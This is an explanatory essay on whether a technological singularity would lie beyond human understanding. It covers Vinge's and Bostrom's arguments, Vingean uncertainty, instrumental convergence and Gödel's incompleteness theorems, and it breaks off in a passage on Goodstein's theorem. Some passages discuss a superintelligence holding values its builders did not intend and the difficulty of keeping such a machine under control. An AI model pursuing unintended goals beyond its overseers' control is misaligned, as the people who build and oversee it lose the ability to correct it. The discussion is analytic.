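# Whether a technological singularity could lie beyond human understanding, and what incompleteness theorems imply about it

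## What the singularity is, and four ways it could be beyond understanding

The technological singularity is a supposed future point at which machines more intelligent than people drive progress and earlier models of the future fail. These machines would be superintelligences, which greatly exceed human performance in nearly every domain. Writers on the subject have often added that people could not understand the world past that point, however hard they tried. Some support this claim with results from mathematics. Logicians proved in the 1930s that every system of axioms of a certain broad kind leaves some questions about whole numbers unsettled, and that for some kinds of question no mechanical method gives the right answer every time. These writers argue that if even mathematics has such limits, a mind far above the human level must be beyond human understanding.

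The comparison works only to the extent that the two kinds of limit are alike, and "beyond understanding" has meant several different things over the history of the idea.

### Where the idea came from

In one sentence of *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, an obituary of his friend the mathematician, Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation between them about the accelerating progress of technology. This progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs as people know them could not continue. The sentence does not mention intelligent machines, and it leaves unclear which of the two men chose the word "singularity". Both knew its technical sense. An essential singularity of a function is a point near which the function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value, so it has no limit there, finite or infinite.

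The statistician I. J. Good brought machines into the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could do the same. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century. He called it the last invention people need ever make, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good expected the machine to surpass its makers, but his proviso makes sense only if they could still understand at least some of what it told them.

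Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science fiction writer, connected the two ideas in an opinion piece in the January 1983 issue of *Omni*. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists it as his first piece in print on the singularity. Vinge compared the coming transition to the centre of a black hole and wrote that afterwards "the world will pass far beyond our understanding" (quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity*). This mattered to him as a writer, and he complained that anyone setting a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to hold progress back enough for the world to stay intelligible.

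Ten years later, Vinge (1993) gave the idea its best-known form in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium. He expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. It might come from computers, large networks, close links between people and computers, or biology. He called the event a singularity because, once it arrives, "our old models must be discarded" and a different reality takes over. He thought von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind, whereas he himself considered superhuman intellect the essence of the singularity.

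Vinge gave his clearest account of what he meant by "singularity" in 1998, when he replied one by one to a group of commentators who had criticised the idea. He explained that he had borrowed the word from general relativity and mathematical modelling to mean a place where a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated description becomes necessary. He did not claim that anything becomes infinite, and he thought the word's greatest weakness was that it suggests this. His singularity is much less extreme than the centre of a black hole, because there may be a better model where the simple one fails, and people may be able to learn it.

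Vinge, who did most to spread the claim about understanding, also distinguished a mild and a strong version of it. The mild version, which he still thought very credible, is that progress in a superhuman world would differ in kind from past progress and be less knowable. The strong version is that superhumans would be unknowable. Several commentators rejected it, including the economist Robin Hanson, who argued that a creature with human-level thought could grasp higher levels at least in a general way. Vinge replied that he had no "killer argument" against this. His intuition still favoured the strong version, but over the previous five or ten years he had found a view like Hanson's increasingly plausible.

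Infinities do appear in some mathematical models of Good's explosion. The philosopher David Thorstad, a critic of the whole idea, works out in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022) how fast intelligence would have to grow. At 2 percent a year, it would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. Even if it doubled every two years, it would take twenty years, which is too slow to call an explosion. Most modellers therefore choose hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity at a finite date. In one such model, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Nobody expects an actual machine to become infinitely intelligent. The infinity means that the model no longer describes anything, which is close to what Vinge originally meant by "singularity".

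### Three schools and three claims

By the 2000s, people were using "singularity" for several theories. Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on AI risk, sorted them into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a stronger claim.

The school of Accelerating Change, which Yudkowsky associates with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, holds that technological change feeds on itself and therefore speeds up. Its strong claim is that this change follows curves smooth enough for forecasters to date future inventions fairly precisely. The Intelligence Explosion is Good's theory. In its strong form, each improvement in intelligence sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, like a nuclear chain reaction. Yudkowsky credits the Event Horizon school to Vinge and regards it as the original meaning of "singularity". Its core claim is that minds smarter than human ones will make a future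 different in kind from anything gadgets alone could produce, and its strong claim is that this future is "absolutely unpredictable".

Yudkowsky argued that the core claims support one another, but the strong claims contradict one another. For example, someone who extends today's trend in computer chips to 2099 is making the sort of forecast that the strong Event Horizon claim rules out. Evidence that technology is speeding up, or that machines are improving machines, is therefore no evidence that people will be unable to understand the outcome.

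Only the Event Horizon school is about understanding. LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate has taken place, defines the event horizon thesis as the view that the results of superintelligence will be alien and unpredictable, in a way qualitatively different from those of other technology. "Alien" and "unpredictable" are separate claims. The usual argument for the thesis is that anyone who could always predict a superintelligence would have to be one, which supports "unpredictable" but not "alien". The physical metaphor can also mislead. An event horizon is the boundary of a black hole, and nothing that happens inside it, light included, can reach an observer outside. But The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* reports a remark by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that a traveller who falls through the horizon notices nothing special. People living through a singularity would be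 in the traveller's position, and the metaphor gives no reason to think that the traveller cannot understand his surroundings.

Bostrom drew the most useful distinction in 1998, as one of Vinge's commentators, when he separated at least three claims that people make with the word "singularity". Verticality is the claim that technological change becomes extremely fast. Superintelligence is the claim that minds far beyond the human level come to exist. Unpredictability is the claim that people cannot know what the world will be like afterwards. Vinge seemed to believe all three, but any of them could be false while another is true. Molecular manufacturing might bring very rapid change without superintelligence. Vinge agreed that this would not be a singularity, because he treated verticality as a plausible side effect of superintelligence. People might also foresee the main features of a world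 with both superintelligence and rapid change.

Bostrom doubted the third claim, unpredictability, and regretted that some people had made it part of the definition. He pointed out that it is a strong claim, since it means that people cannot come to know much about a world after the singularity, not just that they know little now. If that were true, nobody would have any reason to try to steer the event towards a good outcome.

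Researchers disagreed at the end of 2026 about whether a singularity had begun. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in July that it had. The computer scientist Stuart Russell answered "No, and nor does Altman", according to TechCentral's *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reported on a November study by the research organisation METR, which found that models at the AI company Anthropic had been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI, with human researchers still in control. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who wrote that, by METR's account, AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training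 alone. Thorstad had argued four years earlier that such growth eventually slows, because good ideas get harder to find and a single bottleneck is enough to slow it. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks, though Anthropic redacted much of the report.

None of this settles whether a superintelligence will ever exist. The question here is what people would be unable to understand about one if it did.

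### Four meanings of "beyond understanding"

There are at least four answers, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

- An agent is unpredictable to an observer who cannot foresee its particular actions, even if the observer could follow them afterwards. A beginner cannot guess a chess master's next move, but sees the point of it once the master explains.
- Something is incomprehensible to an observer who could not grasp its correct explanation even when given it. No amount of patience will teach a dog what a mortgage is.
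- A statement is unprovable in a system when the system's rules do not lead to it, and a class of questions is undecidable when no one method answers them all. The printed rules of a card game may fail to settle a disputed hand, however long the players study them.
- A task is infeasible when it is solvable in principle but would take more time or memory than anyone has. A thief trying a twenty-digit lock at one combination a second would need about three trillion years to try them all.

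The strongest form of the event horizon thesis is that the singularity would be beyond understanding in the second sense. The argument for the thesis supports only the first sense, and the theorems people cite in its favor concern the third. The second and third senses are very different. Mathematicians understood Fermat's Last Theorem for some 350 years before Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s. They knew what it meant and what would count as a counterexample, but they had no proof. A statement that no one could ever prove from the usual axioms might be just as easy to understand.

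A mind's reasoning can be too long for a person to follow without being beyond human understanding, and Vinge's two kinds of superhuman mind show the difference. He called a human-like mind that merely runs very fast "weakly superhuman". At a million times human speed, it would get through a year of thought in about half a minute. A person could follow any one of its steps but would not live long enough to read them all. "Strong superhumanity" would be a better kind of mind. Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run at high speed for a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight, and plainly thought not. If people stand to a superintelligence as dogs stand to people, more time will not help them understand it. The comparison assumes that they do, which is still an open question.

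### Formal systems, algorithms and kinds of limit

The third meaning has a precise form, which needs four terms.

A formal system is a fixed set of axioms and rules for deriving new statements from them, all written in an exact notation. The rules depend only on the shapes of the symbols, not their meanings, so a machine can apply them. School geometry is an earlier, looser version that leaves some steps to the reader's judgement.

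A proof in such a system is a finite list of statements. Each is an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a rule, and the last is the statement proved. Checking a proof is routine, even when finding it was very hard. Refuting a statement means proving its negation. A statement is independent of a system if the system can neither prove nor refute it.

An algorithm, such as long division, is a finite list of exact instructions that someone could carry out step by step without insight or luck. A class of yes-or-no questions is undecidable if no single algorithm answers every question in it correctly. Only classes with infinitely many questions can be undecidable. Any single question has a trivial algorithm that answers it correctly, either the one that always prints "yes" or the one that always prints "no", even if nobody knows which.

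A Turing machine, which the mathematician Alan Turing described in 1936, is an idealised computer that makes the notion of an algorithm exact. It has an endless tape divided into squares and a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time. A finite table specifies, for each symbol and internal state, what to write, which way to move and when to stop. Given enough time, a Turing machine can compute anything that a modern computer can. Most logicians accept the Church–Turing thesis, which says that Turing machines can carry out every algorithm. It is called a thesis because nobody can prove that an informal notion matches a formal one.

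Limits can be relative or absolute. A relative limit applies to one specified system, method or mind. Pierre Wantzel proved in 1837, for example, that no one can divide every angle into three equal parts with a compass and an unmarked straightedge, but two marks on the straightedge make it possible. An absolute limit applies to every possible system, method and mind. For example, nobody will ever find two even numbers whose sum is odd. Independence is always relative, because a second system that takes the unprovable statement as an axiom proves it in one line. Undecidability limits every algorithm, so it is absolute only if no mind can do what algorithms cannot.

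The claim about the singularity concerns a relative limit, in which human minds could not understand something that the superintelligence presumably does. A theorem that limits every algorithm would also limit a superintelligent computer, so it cannot by itself show that the computer could understand something people could not.

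## The argument that a smarter mind cannot be predicted

The argument that people could not predict a superintelligence is short and uses no theorem. Vinge met a version of it early in his writing career. He had published a story about a chimpanzee with artificially raised intelligence, and the important sequel would have been about the first human being to get the same treatment. He never wrote it. When he tried something similar, the editor John Campbell turned it down and told him "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author has to think of what a superhuman character says and does before writing it down, and an author who could do that would be superhuman too.

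The general argument has five steps:

1. Suppose you could always predict what a superintelligence would do.
2. In any situation, you could then work out what it would do in your place, and do that.
3. You would therefore be as capable as the superintelligence.
4. You are not as capable as the superintelligence.
5. So you cannot always predict what it would do.

The logic is valid, but two of the steps need a restriction. Being able to predict an action is enough for doing it only if the predictor can carry it out. A coach may know to a tenth of a second how fast a sprinter will run and still be unable to run that fast. This mostly isn't a problem for thinking, because anyone who can predict a proof word for word has the proof, and anyone who can predict a chess move can play it. The claim that you are less capable also needs a restriction, because it may be false in a very simple game. A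 careful child can play noughts and crosses perfectly, so no superintelligence can play it better.

### What the argument rules out

The argument rules out only the exact prediction of every action a superintelligence takes. A single wrong prediction is enough to make "you can always predict it" false. Someone might still predict most of its actions, the general kind of thing it will do, or the result.

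The argument also does not depend on anything specific to superintelligence. Every step applies equally to a chess grandmaster. An ordinary club player cannot always predict a grandmaster's moves, because a player who could would play like a grandmaster. Yet nobody concludes that grandmasters are beyond human understanding. The event horizon thesis holds that a singularity would be unpredictable in some way that earlier technologies were not, and that claim needs a different argument.

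### Moves and outcomes in chess

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov over six games in 1997, is a good test of how much prediction remains possible. Its builders made it a stronger player than themselves, and in doing so gave up the ability to foresee its moves. If they could have foreseen them, they could have played as well as it did, and none of them was anywhere near Kasparov's level.

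Deep Blue's builders did know how it chose its moves. It searched through possible moves and replies, scored the positions they led to, and played the move with the best score. This method steers the game towards positions in which the machine wins, so its builders could expect it to beat almost anyone, even though they couldn't tell how it would win any particular game.

Chess players have a formula for how confident such an expectation should be. The Elo system, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, gives each player a rating based on past results. If a player's rating is *d* points higher than the opponent's, then

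expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. Between equals *d* is 0, and the expected score is 1/(1 + 1), or 0.5. For a gap of 400 points it is 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91, and for a gap of 800 it is 1/(1 + 0.01), or about 0.99. Over a hundred games, the weaker player can hope for about nine points across a gap of 400 and about one point across a gap of 800. The formula is a statistical model, and players seldom meet across gaps as large as 800 points, so the higher figure rests on less evidence.

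Now suppose you are the weaker player. As the gap widens, your opponent finds more moves that you would not have considered, and your guesses about the next move get worse. Some moves stay easy to guess, such as recapturing a piece when nothing else makes sense. But if each guess has a 60 percent chance of being right, the chance of guessing all forty of your opponent's moves in a game is 0.6 to the power of 40, or about one in 750 million. Yet at a gap of 800 points, you can be nearly certain that you will lose.

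It may seem odd that someone could know less about the moves but more about the result, since the moves decide the result. Suppose that before each of Deep Blue's moves, you write down how likely you think each legal move is. If there are twenty and you have no idea which it will choose, you give each 5 percent. A second machine, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random according to those probabilities. At every turn, you have the same expectations about both machines' next move, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue easily.

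An observer with unlimited computing power could not hold both beliefs, because she could multiply your probabilities for the moves in each possible game, add up the products for the games the machine wins, and get the same total for both machines. Nobody can do that sum for chess, so a real person can base his beliefs about who wins on what he knows about how the machine chooses, rather than on his beliefs about the moves.

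The two machines differ most clearly when one makes a move you thought unlikely. If RandomBlue makes it, the draw landed on a move you rated low, probably for good reason, and your chances have improved. Deep Blue plays the move with the highest score. If it plays one you had dismissed, the most likely explanation is that the move is better than you thought, and you should expect to lose sooner. A bug can also cause surprising moves, so this inference is only as good as the evidence that the machine plays well.

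Writers on AI safety use the term "Vingean uncertainty" for being unsure what a smarter agent will do but confident of the outcome it will bring about. They named it after Vinge, although it contradicts the strong version of his claim.

Vingean uncertainty requires the observer to know the agent's goal. Deep Blue's builders knew its goal because they had programmed it. An AI that designs a more capable successor would be in the same position, and would have to judge the successor by its goal and method instead of its particular actions. Chess is also an easy case because anyone who knows the rules can recognise a checkmate. An observer who predicts that Deep Blue will win therefore knows exactly what to expect on the board, whereas for many other goals it is less clear what success would look like.

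### Working out the moves by hand

An obvious objection to the argument is that someone can, it seems, predict a superhuman player perfectly without being as capable as it is. Deep Blue was a computer running a program, and a patient person with the full instructions and enough paper and pencils could carry them out by hand to find the move it would make. She could do this for every move of every game while barely knowing how to play chess.

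Whether this refutes the argument depends on what "capable" means. If it means the quality of the moves she can produce with the instructions in front of her, then she is as capable as Deep Blue, and prediction does bring capability with it. If it means skill of her own, she has gained none. She could not say why any of the moves is good, and if someone took the instructions away, she would play as badly as before. She supplies only the labour, and the skill is in the program. (Whether a person who followed every step would thereby understand the play is a further question, about what understanding is.)

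The argument works on the first meaning, but only because prediction would take too long. Someone who has Deep Blue's program could predict its moves in principle, and only her slowness prevents her from doing so in practice. In email posts from a debate about the singularity (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), the programmer Hal Finney remarked that Deep Blue could look at billions of chess positions. If one move requires just one billion, and she works through a position every minute without sleeping, predicting that move will take her about 1,900 years.

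She could run the program on a second computer and get the answer in time, but she would then be consulting a copy of the smarter player rather than foreseeing its move herself. This method would be harder to use on a superintelligence acting in the world, because the copy would need everything that the original reads and measures, whereas Deep Blue needed little more than the position on the board and the time on the clock. If the original learned of the forecast, it could also do something else to prove the forecast wrong, though predictors of any intelligence face that difficulty.

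An observer can get around the argument in two ways. She can predict results instead of actions, which requires knowing the superintelligence's goal, or she can copy the whole computation, which requires resources that people mostly do not have. Neither lets her work out the superintelligence's next action just by thinking about it.

### A wall or a fog

In his 1993 essay, Vinge wrote that science fiction writers had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". Hanson explains in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that conversations about the singularity ranged too widely to examine it properly, so he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version. Thirteen did, Vinge answered them, and two weeks of open debate on a mailing list followed in September 1998.

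Bostrom supported his doubts about unpredictability with some predictions. He expected a superintelligence to spread through space in every direction at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several superintelligences competed, which he thought unlikely, economic reasoning would let people predict part of their behaviour, because competitors have to use resources efficiently. People might predict much more from a superintelligence's values. The people who build the first one should be able to influence its values, and its technology will let it reshape the world to suit those values. Bostrom concluded that the future might have only a few "tracks", one for each value that the builders are likely to hold, and that on each track the world would settle into the state that best satisfies that value.

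This is Vingean uncertainty on the largest scale, and it holds only if the condition about goals is met. Bostrom recognised that a superintelligence might have values that nobody intended, but he thought this would take a serious mistake. That was easier to believe in 1998, when the obvious example was a machine like Deep Blue, whose builders chose what it counted as a good position. Developers now train AI models on data, and they cannot directly read a model's goals from the billions of numbers that training produces.

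Bostrom also saw that knowing a superintelligence's goal may not tell people much about the outcome. Suppose everyone knows that it intends to fill the universe with as much pleasure as possible. It might still be very hard to work out which arrangement of matter contains the most pleasure, and a person might have no idea what such pleasures feel like. A chess player who expects a checkmate, by contrast, can picture the result. Bostrom allowed that posthumans could be as incomprehensible to people in this sense as people are to goldfish, while remaining predictable in many useful ways.

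The physicist Michael Nielsen took Vinge's "unknowable" to mean "unpredictable", and pointed out that prediction requires only giving different probabilities to different possible futures, not certainty. Before the 1996 American presidential election, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but anyone who looked at the evidence could say that it was very likely. On this definition, the future after a singularity would be unpredictable only if people had no reason to think any outcome more likely than any other, an idea Nielsen found ridiculous.

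His definition counts even a 51 to 49 estimate as a prediction, but Nielsen had a more substantial aim, which was to exclude futures that the laws of physics forbid. In 1982, for example, two groups of researchers noticed, using facts known since the 1920s, that quantum mechanics rules out any device that copies an unknown quantum state. People can therefore discover what future technology will never do without knowing how it will work. Vinge had once suggested that after the singularity any goal would be attainable if people could state it and measure success objectively, but he agreed that Nielsen had found clear goals that are unattainable.

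Limits like these rule out some outcomes but leave many others possible. Nielsen was unsure whether anyone could say much about the social, political and economic institutions of such a world, since forecasters do badly even with today's institutions. Another commentator, Alexander Chislenko, objected to the whole idea of a singularity on similar grounds. He argued that nobody has a good model of how present-day technological society develops, so for most people its future is already unpredictable. If he is right, a singularity would add to a kind of ignorance we already have.

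Posts on the mailing list also discussed Vinge's comparison with animals. Finney considered the idea that people would understand posthumans as little as insects understand people, and noted that insects do rather well. Butterflies keep away from large animals, including people, who sometimes try to catch them. Lice, fleas and cockroaches have lived off people for thousands of years. None of these insects has any idea what a person is thinking, but each behaves as if it had a crude model of human behaviour that is good enough for the few things that matter to it. Finney concluded that people might likewise foresee some simple facts about posthumans without coming close to appreciating their thoughts. This success is modest, and evolution helped the insects by killing off those with worse models. People facing a new kind of mind would have to predict it correctly with much less practice.

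Hanson thought that foresight fades gradually into a fog of possibilities, as it always has, rather than stopping at a wall. "I see no sharp horizon", he wrote, though he allowed that new kinds of minds might make the fog somewhat thicker. He pointed out that Vinge had reached his own view by using existing concepts to think about what minds could be like, and that Vinge admitted he liked to think about what would come after the singularity. Hanson was more concerned that the word "unknowable" had stopped many able thinkers from looking past the singularity at all. He said that some of Vinge's admirers scolded anyone who tried, and he asked Vinge to scold those admirers instead.

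Vinge did not go that far, but he did soften his claim. He said that he enjoyed speculating about superhumans, and that if the change came slowly, such speculation would be "a matter of life and death". He now put first the milder claim that superhuman progress would be "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". This concerns only the progress that superhumans would make, and a new technology may baffle someone who still has a fair idea of what its makers want.

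Though he still leaned towards the strong version, he described a kind of superhuman that would be fairly easy to imagine. The conscious part of a human mind is probably a small fraction of the whole, and the rest supplies it with hunches and ideas. A superhuman might have a conscious part no deeper than a person's, but make its decisions using hunches from a vastly more capable unconscious, like a human being with extraordinarily good intuition. Other people might understand what it wanted and decided, but they could not anticipate the hunches it acted on, and it might be unable to explain them itself.

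Hanson wrote on 7 September that Vinge had "mostly satisfied" him that he did not mean "unknowable" literally, even if Vinge still liked the word. Hanson saw the remaining disagreement as one about timing. He wrote that most thoughtful people would accept that their descendants a billion years from now may be very hard to imagine, while Vinge expected a change of that size within a few years of the first superhuman machines.

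Nine days later, Vinge told Finney and colleagues that his two main claims did not specify or restrict what a posthuman world would be like. He then ranked a very fast transition through widely distributed computing as the most likely possibility, followed by no singularity at all, because engineers never learn to manage such complex software. He called betting on this "really foolish", but by Nielsen's definition he was making a prediction. He was predicting how the singularity would arrive, however, and said nothing as definite about what would follow.

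### When the goal is unknown

Vingean uncertainty adds to the argument only if we know what the agent is trying to achieve. Suppose you are 90 percent sure that a chess program is built to win, and you think that otherwise it is built to lose, which any competent player can do at will. Its expected score is then 0.9 times the figure from the Elo formula, which is about 0.82 with a rating advantage of 400 points and about 0.89 with 800. The expected score can never pass 0.9, however strong the program becomes. An observer cannot be more confident of the outcome than of the goal, and past a certain point greater intelligence in the agent adds almost nothing to the observer's confidence in the outcome.

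An observer who doesn't know a smarter mind's goal can still make some predictions about it, because very different goals often require the same means. A chess program might be built to win, to make the game last as long as possible, or to promote as many pawns as it can. All three programs have to avoid checkmate, so the observer can expect the program to defend its king without knowing which one it is. AI safety writers call this pattern instrumental convergence. Bostrom's forecast that a superintelligence would spread through space relies on it, since matter and energy are useful for almost any goal. But a program built to lose will not protect its king, and an agent that wants something small and local may have no reason to spread through space.

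The same reasoning can work backwards, from a device to the fact that someone designed it. If explorers found a huge alien machine whose purpose they could not guess, they might still recognise that its metal pipes keep their shape under pressure, or that its superconducting cables carry power with almost no loss. They could reasonably conclude that its makers were highly intelligent and wanted energy for something. But without knowing what the energy was for, they would have little idea what the machine was going to do.

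Even this assumes that people would recognise a superintelligence's work as the work of a mind. In his reply to Nielsen, Vinge suggested that they might take it for a force of nature instead. They could still study its regularities, as they do with the weather, and infer from the laws of physics some things that it could never do. But they could not reason from its goals, because they would not know that it had any.

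## What Gödel's incompleteness theorems say, and whom they bind

Even if nobody can predict a smarter mind, people might still be able to follow its reasoning afterwards. Writers who think this would be impossible often appeal to the two incompleteness theorems of the Austrian logician Kurt Gödel. What the theorems imply about a superintelligence depends on the exact conditions under which they apply.

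### The first theorem

In its modern form, the first theorem applies to any formal system that is consistent (it never proves a contradiction), has axioms that an algorithm can list, and contains enough arithmetic. For every such system, there is a sentence in the system's language that the system can neither prove nor refute.

The theorem would be false without any one of these conditions. An inconsistent system leaves no sentence unproved, because in ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction. If the axioms did not have to be listable, every true sentence about whole numbers could be an axiom. That system would be consistent and would answer every question about whole numbers, but nobody could use it, because no algorithm could list its axioms.

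The arithmetic condition is easy to meet. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, seven simple axioms about zero, the next number, addition and multiplication are enough. Without multiplication the theorem no longer applies, and Mojżesz Presburger showed in 1929 that the theory of adding whole numbers is complete. Alfred Tarski later proved that Euclidean geometry and the algebra of the real numbers are also complete. The algebra of the real numbers has both addition and multiplication, but its language cannot define the whole numbers.

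A system covered by Gödel's first theorem stays incomplete whatever axioms people add, as long as the larger system is consistent and an algorithm can still list its axioms. By contrast, if a system is incomplete only because someone left out an axiom, putting the axiom back completes it.

### How the proof works

We will call the system *F*. Gödel began by turning statements about proofs into statements about numbers. Suppose the symbol "0" has the number 1 and the symbol "=" has the number 2. We can code the sentence "0 = 0" by raising the first three primes to the powers 1, 2 and 1 and multiplying the results, which gives 2 × 9 × 5 = 90. Anyone given 90 can factorise it to recover the sentence. A proof is a list of sentences, so it gets a number in the same way, from the codes of its lines. The numbers quickly become enormous, but the argument doesn't require anyone to write them out.

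Checking a proof is now a calculation. "The number *n* codes a proof in *F* of the sentence with code *m*" is a claim about two whole numbers, much like "*n* is divisible by *m*". *F* contains enough arithmetic to do the calculation, so it can prove the claim if it is true and disprove it if it is false.

The next step is to build a sentence about its own code. Some formulas have a blank where a number can go, such as "_ is even". The following formula also has one, and Gödel showed how to write it in the language of arithmetic:

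*Take the formula with code _ and put that code in its blank. The resulting sentence has no proof in F.*

This formula has its own code, *b*. Putting *b* in the blank gives a sentence, *G*, which is true exactly when the sentence you get by putting *b* in the blank of the formula with code *b* has no proof in *F*. That sentence is *G* itself, so *G* is true exactly when *G* has no proof in *F*, and *F* can prove this equivalence. Popular accounts often paraphrase *G* as "I am not provable". The Stanford Encyclopedia advises caution about this, since *G* is a statement about whole numbers and the proof needs only the equivalence.

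Suppose *F* proves *G*. Then some number codes the proof, and *F* can verify that it does, so *F* also proves that *G* has a proof. By the equivalence, *F* then proves the negation of *G* as well, which makes *F* inconsistent. So if *F* is consistent, it has no proof of *G*.

Now suppose *F* refutes *G*. By the equivalence, *F* then proves that some number codes a proof of *G*. But no such proof exists, so *F* also proves, for each particular number, that it does not code one. This is absurd but not a contradiction, because no single proof in *F* can check infinitely many numbers one by one. Gödel had to exclude this case with an assumption slightly stronger than consistency.

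J. Barkley Rosser removed that assumption in 1936 with a different sentence, *R*, which is true exactly when every proof of *R* in *F* is preceded by a refutation of *R* with a smaller code. Suppose a consistent *F* refutes *R*, and the refutation has code *m*. No number up to *m* codes a proof of *R*, and *F* can establish this by checking the numbers one by one. *F* can therefore prove that any proof of *R* would have a larger code than the refutation. This implies *R*, so *F* proves *R* as well, which contradicts its consistency. A similar check shows that a consistent *F* cannot prove *R* either. Rosser's argument requires checking only finitely many numbers, whereas Gödel's had to cover infinitely many.

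Logicians call this kind of proof a diagonal argument. It takes a given system and builds a case that this particular system cannot handle. Gödel's proof also shows that *G* is true if *F* is consistent, since *G* amounts to the claim that no number codes a proof of *G* in *F*, and if *F* is consistent, none does.

### The second theorem

*F* can express its own consistency as the claim that no number codes a proof of "0 = 1" in *F*. The second theorem is that if *F* is consistent, it cannot prove this claim.

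The proof of the second theorem reuses half of the proof of the first. Gödel had shown that if *F* is consistent, it cannot prove *G*. This reasoning is elementary, and *F* can reproduce it if *F* contains slightly more arithmetic than the first theorem requires. *F* can then prove "if *F* is consistent, then *G*". If *F* could also prove that it is consistent, it could combine the two to prove *G*, which it cannot do if it is consistent.

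Gödel announced the first theorem at a conference in Königsberg on 7 September 1930. Von Neumann, the mathematician in Ulam's story about an approaching singularity, was in the audience and saw its importance at once. On 20 November he wrote to Gödel that he had found a remarkable consequence, the second theorem. Gödel had already found it and sent it to the publisher.

A proof in *F* that *F* is consistent would not reassure anyone who doubted *F*, because an inconsistent system can prove every statement, including that it is consistent. The theorem does not rule out proving a system's consistency by other means. In 1936, Gerhard Gentzen proved the consistency of Peano arithmetic, the standard system for whole numbers, using a principle that Peano arithmetic cannot prove.

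### Stronger systems and their gaps

Adding *G* to *F* as an axiom makes *G* provable, but the enlarged system has a new Gödel sentence that it can neither prove nor refute.

Mathematicians usually get stronger systems in more interesting ways. Peano arithmetic consists of simple axioms for adding and multiplying, and the principle of induction: if 0 has a property, and the next number has it whenever a given number does, then every whole number has it. Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Second-order arithmetic, which also deals with sets of whole numbers, can prove Peano arithmetic consistent but not itself. Third-order arithmetic adds sets of those sets and proves second-order arithmetic consistent. *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (Cheng, 2019) explains that the pattern continues through the stronger systems of set theory, with each system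 proving a truth that the one before it cannot prove.

ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, is much stronger than all these systems of arithmetic and more than strong enough for ordinary mathematics, but it cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent. Set theorists go further by adding large cardinal axioms, which assert that there are infinite sets so big that ZFC cannot prove they exist. Assuming even one inaccessible cardinal, one of the smaller kinds, is enough to prove that ZFC is consistent. Larger cardinals settle questions that mathematicians had asked for other reasons. One such question, open for decades, was whether every set of real numbers with a certain fairly simple kind of definition has a well-defined length. ZFC turned out to be unable to settle it. In the 1980s, Hugh Woodin, Donald Martin and John Steel showed that the answer is yes if there are enough of what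 are now called Woodin cardinals. Many set theorists find these axioms plausible, though they are more controversial than ZFC.

Cheng points out that a consistent system can become inconsistent when you climb this ladder by adding the axiom "this system is consistent". For example, take Peano arithmetic and add the axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent". By the second theorem, the result is consistent if Peano arithmetic is, since otherwise Peano arithmetic could prove its own consistency. But the new axiom is false, and it implies that the enlarged system is inconsistent too. If you now add the true statement that the enlarged system is consistent, you get a contradiction. A mind that wants to keep climbing therefore has to start from axioms that are consistent and free of certain false consequences. The safest starting point is a sound system, in which everything provable is true.

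### Goodstein's theorem

The Gödel sentence of a real system would be a huge formula that interests only logicians. But Peano arithmetic also cannot prove Goodstein's theorem, a statement about whole numbers that a patient schoolchild can understand and that Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944.

Start with any whole number and write it as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents written in the same way. For example, 3 is 2 + 1, and 4 is 2². Change every 2 to a 3 and subtract 1. Write the result using powers of 3, change every 3 to a 4, and subtract 1 again. Keep going in the same way, raising the base by one each time. Starting from 3 gives the following sequence:

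| Base | Number written in that base | Value | With ω in place of the base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 + 1 | 3 | ω + 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | ω |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, for instance, 2 + 1 becomes 3 + 1, and subtracting 1 leaves 3. From base 4 onwards, the number is smaller than the base, so raising the base no longer changes it and it falls by 1 each time.

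If the sequence starts from 4, changing 2² to 3³ and subtracting 1 gives 26, and the next terms are 41, 60, 83 and 109. The sequence keeps growing until its terms have about 121 million digits, stays level for an immense number of steps, and then falls by 1 at a time until it reaches 0. Goodstein's theorem is that the sequence reaches 0 from every starting number.

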